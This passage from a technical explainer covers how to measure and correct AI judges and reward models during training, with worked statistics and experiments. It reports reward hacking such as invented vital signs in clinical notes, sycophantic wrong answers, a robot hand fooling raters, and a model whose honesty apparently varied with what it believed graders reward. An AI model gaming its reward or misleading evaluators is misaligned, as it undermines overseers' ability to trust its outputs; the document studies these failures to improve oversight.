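| 90% | +0.27 | −0.09 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 100% | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

When every answer contains the trick, the score is too high by the same 0.4 for all of them. It therefore separates better answers from worse ones as well as it did originally, and the correlation returns to its original value. A team that watched only the correlation would see it drop and then recover, even though true quality fell throughout.

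The mean residual measures how far off a correction from the start of training would now be. The transport test for borrowed calibrations uses the same quantity, and here the test is repeated at each checkpoint. With 200 labels, the test again reliably detects only shifts of about 0.04 or more. If the tests were independent, testing 20 checkpoints at the usual 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 64% of the time, so a long run needs a stricter threshold.

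Teams should compute the mean residual from calibrated scores, because with raw scores it can fall even when the relation between score and quality hasn't changed. Suppose the raw scores have the same standard deviation as the labels, 0.25, and a correlation of 0.7 with them. Best-of-10 then raises the average raw score by 0.38 but average quality by only 0.27, so the mean residual falls by about 0.12. Calibrating with a straight-line fit of labels on raw scores removes this effect. A positive mean residual may reflect a real improvement that the calibration understates, as with the borrowed calibrations.

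A negative mean residual shows that quality has risen less than the scores suggest, which can happen before quality starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was already overstating the gain before the gold reward peaked. To find the peak, a team has to compare the quality estimates themselves, and small declines are hard to detect. In the earlier example with r = 0.7, distinguishing a three-point difference from zero took about 280 labels per model.

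The residual variance determines the width of the interval when the calibrated scores have full weight, and it can help detect uneven errors that don't show up in the other figures. If the judge starts to overrate some answers and underrate others by the same amount, the mean residual stays at zero but the variance rises. The estimate of average quality is still right, but further training will favour the overrated answers. In the table, the variance is highest when half of the answers contain the trick and returns to normal once all of them do, so a fall in the variance does not prove recovery.

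The team can still use the correlation for budgeting, to work out how much the scores currently reduce the number of labels it needs and whether to buy more labels or more scores for the next checkpoint. But a team that treats the correlation as a safety alarm will get both false alarms and false reassurance.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

An unbiased estimate of average quality can be accurate and still miss the failures users would care about most. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are disastrous, such as those giving dangerous medical advice. A random sample of 200 labeled answers has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including none of them. Even if each disastrous answer has a quality of zero instead of 0.7, the average falls by only 0.007, well within a margin of ±0.025.

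One remedy is to estimate the rate of disasters separately and to choose outputs for labelling for that purpose. Seeing at least one disaster with 95% probability takes 299 random labels if the rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Labelling suspicious outputs at a higher rate can be more efficient. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, including 80 of the 100 disasters. If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs, they can expect to find 16 disasters among the flagged ones. After weighting, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a uniform sample of the same size. But there is still about an 81% chance that they find none of the 20 unflagged disasters, so they will probably miss kinds of failure that the detector does not recognise.

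Optimization can also turn a rare failure into a common one. If 1% of answers contain a flaw that happens to earn the highest scores, best-of-10 returns a flawed answer for 10% of prompts and best-of-100 for 63%. A team can use this to its advantage, because best-of-100 needs no training. Labelling 200 best-of-100 answers before an RL run would turn up about 127 flawed ones, where 200 ordinary answers would contain about two. (Collecting labels in advance from the range of outputs that training might favour is part of the next section.)

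Such a preview covers only flaws that the starting policy already produces occasionally. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the onset of reward hacking cannot be predicted from the initial policy alone. A higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an earlier onset, and a policy that hacked little at first could discover an exploit during training and rapidly amplify it. The training recipe also affected how hacking developed. *SimHack* therefore bases its predictions on a few earlier runs in the same environment. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep labelling throughout the run rather than stop after a few clean checkpoints. If an exploit can spread quickly, a sample from 100 steps earlier may be a poor guide to the current policy.

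### Raters misled by the trained model

Fresh labels protect the estimate against errors in the score, but not against errors in the labels themselves. A reward model is trained on human preferences, so optimizing a policy against its score indirectly trains the policy to win the approval of the people who gave those preferences. The policy can do this by improving its work or by making bad work look good. In the second case, human ratings rise along with the scores. The mean residual, the correlation and the residual variance can all stay the same, because the scores and the ratings contain the same error.

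The main limitation Gao and colleagues name in their experiments is that their gold model defined the truth, so they could not observe a gap between labels and what people actually want. They cite a 2017 case in which a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The raters labeled the video clips honestly, but the camera angle hid the failure from all of them, so a random sample of labels of any size would have indicated that the hand was succeeding.

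More recent evidence concerns models that may adapt to what they believe a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took an early and a late checkpoint from the RL training of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. It trained copies of each on invented documents saying either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse. It then counted how often each copy broke an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a coding task. The late checkpoint may have broken its promise more often after training on the documents saying that graders reward completion. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate.

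The result is tentative and does not measure whether human raters were deceived, but it bears on how teams collect labels. If a model's honesty depends on what it infers the grader will reward, it may answer differently in an obvious test than in ordinary use. Labels on even a random sample of test outputs could then misstate quality in ordinary use. Sampling outputs from real use, where privacy rules allow it, avoids this error, but raters can still misjudge what they see.

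The same arithmetic that corrects a judge can correct the raters. A team pays for a much more careful check of a small random sample, for example by experts who have time to run the code or read the sources. The ordinary human rating then becomes the proxy and the expert verdict the gold label:

estimate = (mean score) + (mean of rating − score) + (mean of expert verdict − rating)

The estimate is now unbiased for the average expert verdict, whatever errors the raters made, but the extra correction makes it noisier. If the difference between expert verdict and rating has a standard deviation of 0.2, then 50 expert checks add a standard error of 0.028, more than twice the 0.013 from the earlier stages. Fifty checks would be enough to detect that raters have become ten points too generous, but probably not three.

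Experts can be fooled as well, and on some tasks nobody can check the answer reliably. For programs with thorough tests or questions with known answers, a team can measure whether raters accept more wrong answers as training proceeds. If the rate rises, the team has reason to distrust ratings on similar tasks that have no answer key. A steady rate would be weaker evidence that those ratings are reliable, because the policy may have learned to persuade raters mainly on tasks where nobody can check.

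## Correcting a judge before a model is trained on it

Labels on a trained policy's outputs show whether training has gone wrong, but a team can also use labels earlier, to correct the judge before training starts. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should label for this purpose. In their procedure, experts label n outputs, and the team uses these labels to correct the judge (for instance by rewriting its instructions), then trains the policy on the corrected judge. Teams often label outputs of the base policy, the model before this training, but this fails when the judge overrates something the base policy rarely writes.

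### One good output and many rare bad ones

In the simplest example that Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse, a policy can produce one good output, with quality Y = 0, or one of many bad outputs, each with quality Y = −1. The judge gives the good output 0 and every bad output a positive score. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, the judge scores each of them 1, and the base policy produces a bad output 1% of the time.

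This judge is exactly right on 99% of the base policy's outputs, and its mean residual is only −0.02. But under the exponential reweighting described earlier, training at an optimization pressure of t = 5 makes each bad output 148 times more likely relative to a good one, which raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%. Training on true quality would have lowered that share to less than 0.01%.

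If the team corrects the judge only on outputs that experts have labelled, a sample of 200 base outputs lets it correct about two of the 100 bad ones, and training still raises the share of bad outputs to 59.5%. Finding all 100 would take about 52,000 labels on average, because each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a draw. If all 101 outputs were equally likely to be labelled, finding the 100 bad ones would take about 520 labels, and 200 labels would lower the share after training to about 17%.

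Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this gap is general. Labelling base outputs takes more labels than the best sampling rule by a factor of roughly one divided by the share of bad outputs, or 100 here. Their correction rule is pessimistic because it doesn't use the label on one output to correct any other. A person who sees one invented blood pressure reading can write a rule against all of them. In practice, the number of labels needed therefore depends more on the number of different kinds of error than on the number of bad outputs.

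### A bound on the damage

Let C be the corrected score. The regret is how much worse the policy trained on C does than a policy trained on true quality, after subtracting a penalty from each for its KL divergence from the base policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (t/2) × coverage factor × Var(Y − C)

The variance is taken over the distribution the labelled outputs come from. It measures the recalibration error, which is the error that remains after the correction. A constant error does not count, because adding the same number to every score does not change training.

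The coverage factor is the largest ratio between how often a trained policy produces an output and how often the sampling rule picks that output for labelling. The maximum is taken over all outputs and over policies trained on C, on Y or on any mixture of the two. The factor is large if training could make an output common that the experts almost never see. In the proof, the training score changes gradually from C to Y, and the policy changes with it. Regret depends on the variance of Y − C over the outputs of the policies along the way, and the coverage factor limits how far this variance can exceed the variance in the labelled distribution.

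Calculating the factor requires knowing Y. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that Y and C both lie within a set distance of the judge's score, and use the largest factor possible under that assumption. Suppose the evaluator in the example assumes that the judge's error has a standard deviation of at most 1 over the outputs of a policy trained on the judge, and differs by at most 2 between any two outputs. The worst-case factor is then about 9,900 for labels on base outputs and about 100 for the best sampling rule.

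The bound is more useful for comparing sampling rules than for predicting harm. For the uncorrected judge in the example, it gives 9.9 even with the best rule, while the actual regret is about 1.0.

### Sampling from the envelope

The best rule is to sample outputs from the envelope distribution. This distribution takes the highest probability that training could give each output under any score within the allowed distance, and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. A theorem that Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987 for data compression implies that this rule gives the smallest worst-case coverage factor.

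Let s be an output's probability under a policy trained on the uncorrected judge, and let d be the most by which the judge may underrate that output relative to the others. The highest probability is

s / [s + (1 − s) × exp(−t × d)]

In the example, s is 0.40 for the good output and 0.006 for each bad one. The highest probability is above 0.99 for every output, so the envelope is almost uniform.

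The team can sample from the envelope by rejection. It trains a policy on the uncorrected judge, draws outputs from it, and is more likely to keep an output the rarer it is under that policy. In the example, the team would keep about one draw in 220, which takes computing time but no extra labels. The number of draws needed can grow quickly, though. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, rejection would keep about one draw in 13 million.

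Alternatively, the team can fine-tune with a bonus added to the judge's score. To compute the bonus, they divide the highest probability by s, take the logarithm, and divide by t. Training on the sum makes the policy itself sample from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues confirmed this in small settings where they could calculate the exact answer, but they say a version for full language models has not yet been demonstrated.

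### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The first experiment trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored how completely each note documented nine elements, such as the patient's history, vital signs and treatment plan. The gold labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger OpenAI model, because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

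The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs even when the model had made them up. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note reported a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72, among other values, and the judge gave it full marks.

Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the note-writing model on the corrected judge and repeated the process with three random seeds. The table compares notes on 16 new conversations. The row for the model before training covers 64 notes, and each of the other rows covers 192.

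| Training updates and source of the eight labelled notes | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Notes with at least three invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| 64 updates, base policy | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| 64 updates, policy trained on the judge | 0.680 | 0.5% |
| 64 updates, envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% |
| 128 updates, base policy | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| 128 updates, envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% |

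At the base rate of 1.6%, a sample of eight notes has about a 12% chance of including one with three or more invented values. The instructions based on base notes only capped or reduced the score for invention, while those based on envelope notes gave the lowest possible score to any invented number.

After 128 updates, quality was 0.095 higher with envelope labels than with base labels (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The envelope labels mainly prevented training from lowering quality, since the final score of 0.658 was well within the margin of error of the untrained model's 0.651. The pattern was similar in an earlier run with older models and one seed, where 17.4% of notes had at least three invented vital signs after correction with base labels, compared with 0.2% with envelope labels.

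### Wrong answers that please the user

The second experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user asks a trivia question and suggests a wrong answer, and the model chooses between that answer and the correct one. Dandapanthula and colleagues instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user. They calculated the exact reweighting at t = 4 instead of training a model, and replaced the judge's score with the truth on every labelled answer.

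"Error" here means the probability that the policy gives the wrong answer, averaged over 58 questions and the different ways of presenting them. It does not measure how often the judge is wrong. The base policy's error was 3.1%. The table gives the error after reweighting for two Qwen judges.

| Source of the labelled answers | 9B judge | 27B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 45.0% | 37.7% |
| 256 labels, base policy | 37.0% | 33.5% |
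| 256 labels, policy trained on the judge | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 256 labels, envelope | 2.3% | 2.1% |

About 97% of the base policy's labels went to correct answers, which the judge did not overrate, while about half of the envelope's went to wrong answers.

The harm from the uncorrected judge rose steeply with optimization pressure. With the 27B judge, the error was 6% at t = 1, 13% at t = 2, 38% at t = 4 and 90% at t = 8. Correcting the judge with 64 base labels reduced the error at t = 8 only to 87%, while 64 envelope labels reduced it to 47%. A correction that is good enough for light training may not be enough for stronger training.

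This experiment isolates the effect of sampling, but it makes labelling artificially hard. Anyone who knows which of two answers is correct also knows that the other is wrong, so 58 labels could have corrected every question. The correction rule doesn't use this inference and corrects a question only once the wrong answer itself has been labelled.

### Whether the envelope is needed

In both experiments, most of the benefit came from labelling the outputs of a policy trained on the uncorrected judge. On clinical notes, this simpler rule did at least as well as the envelope. It led to notes with about one fewer unsupported claim each, and the difference in quality was within the margin of error. Across the three seeds, 17 of the 24 notes each rule picked were the same.

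The formula explains why they were so similar. The quality ratings and the judge's scores both lie between 0 and 1, so the judge's errors on two notes can differ by at most 2. With that limit and the pressure of 10 that Dandapanthula and colleagues used, all notes with a probability far below exp(−20), or two in a billion, get almost the same weight. Almost any note of several hundred words is much less probable than that, so the envelope would be practically identical to the policy trained on the judge. To make it differ, they treated the limit as a tuning setting rather than a belief about the judge's error, allowing values up to 256 and choosing one for each conversation so that rejection kept about 80% of draws.

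The envelope has a clearer advantage when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In one simulation, the judge scored four bad outputs 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At t = 2, reweighting favours the first over the second by a factor of about 400, so nearly all labels on the reweighted policy's outputs go to the first. After 64 labels, regret was still above 3.4, compared with less than 0.2 for envelope labels. The envelope also helps when the judge underrates good outputs, because a policy trained on that judge stops producing them. So far, the evidence for these advantages comes from simulations with at most 17 possible outputs.

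### How well the assumptions hold

Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that an evaluator usually can't verify how far the truth lies from the judge. They suggest basing one of the limits on the typical size of the judge's errors on the outputs of a policy trained on it, but measuring those errors already requires labels on such outputs. In the simulations, they calculated the limits from the true qualities, which a real evaluator would not have. Generous limits also have a drawback, because the envelope doesn't separate harmless rare outputs from harmful ones. When the simulation had 13 good outputs and four equally overrated bad ones, 16 envelope labels gave no benefit.

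Exact reweighting is also an idealization. It can raise the share of any high-scoring output that the base policy might produce, however rarely, while real training can only reinforce outputs that it samples. Suppose 1% of the base policy's outputs have a flaw and score 1 point higher than a good output, while one in 100,000 has a different flaw and scores 3 points higher. At t = 5, exact reweighting raises the rarer flaw's share to 93% of outputs. A real training run might never sample that flaw, or might sample the common one first.

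Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against AI judges. Training generally first exploited a flaw that the starting policy already produced fairly often and that the judge often rewarded, while rarer flaws stayed rare. This is a reason to label outputs from an actual trial run, as in the clinical experiment, rather than rely on the formula alone. But a trial run against the old judge may not reveal the flaws that a longer run against the corrected judge will exploit.

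### Relabelling in rounds

A more established approach is to alternate between labelling and training. In each round, people label outputs of the latest policy, and the team retrains the reward model and continues training the policy against it. In the simulation with four overrated outputs, the first round would mostly correct the worst one, the next policy would shift to the second worst, and so on. Each round requires new labels and another training run.

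*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. Each round added preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization weakened over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was robust, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work, so it is unclear whether one round of envelope labels works better than several smaller rounds with the same total number of labels.

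Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also work in rounds, but start from a reward that a person wrote and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If the original reward ranks a pair correctly, their method discourages any change. If it ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour, since reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high.

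They tested this on four simulated tasks, using simulated preferences instead of human ones. Three of the tasks also appeared in the study by Pan and colleagues, including the one where cars block a highway ramp. After two rounds, the method was clearly ahead of all the alternatives on three tasks and level with the best of them on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat them on every task, even in a test where the reference policy behaved randomly. In the insulin task, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

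Two other methods adjust the reward during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the original labels towards the current policy's outputs and reports better final policies without new labels. This reweighting cannot reveal an exploit that is absent from the original labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrates the judge with labels on the policy's own samples as training proceeds.

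### Labels for repair and labels for estimation

Labels for correcting a judge are most useful where the judge is badly wrong and training might exploit the error. Estimating average quality, however, requires outputs sampled with known probabilities from the policy being evaluated, so one set of labels rarely serves both purposes.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts. People labelled 31 runs, concentrating on difficult cases where two AI judges disagreed. The judges agreed on 23 of the labelled runs, and the human label matched theirs in 18 of those. The paper calls this a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy, which may well be higher on ordinary runs.

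A judge can also look too good on the labels used to correct it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned on 15 code repositories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those 15, but 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 54 include the 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

In the example with 100 bad outputs, about 99% of envelope labels fall on bad outputs, so their average is close to −0.99. After a correction with 200 such labels, the final policy's true average is about −0.17. Inverse-probability weighting does not recover this value, even though the evaluator knows the probability of labelling each output. The correction has made every labelled bad output very unlikely, and the bad outputs that the final policy still produces are the ones nobody labelled. The weighted average is therefore close to 0, which makes the policy look almost perfect. Weighting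 is unbiased only for a policy chosen independently of the labels, such as the base policy, and even there the weights are so uneven that the 200 labels have an effective sample size of about two.

Estimating the final policy's quality therefore requires fresh labels. In the example, a random sample of 200 would include about 34 bad outputs and give a standard error of about 0.027. The team can use the corrected judge as the proxy for PPI but should estimate its weight instead of giving it full weight. The bad outputs that remain after training are those the judge still scores 1, so at full weight PPI would have twice the standard error of an estimate from the labels alone. In the clinical experiment, each run used eight labels to correct the judge and 64 fresh ratings to measure the trained policy.
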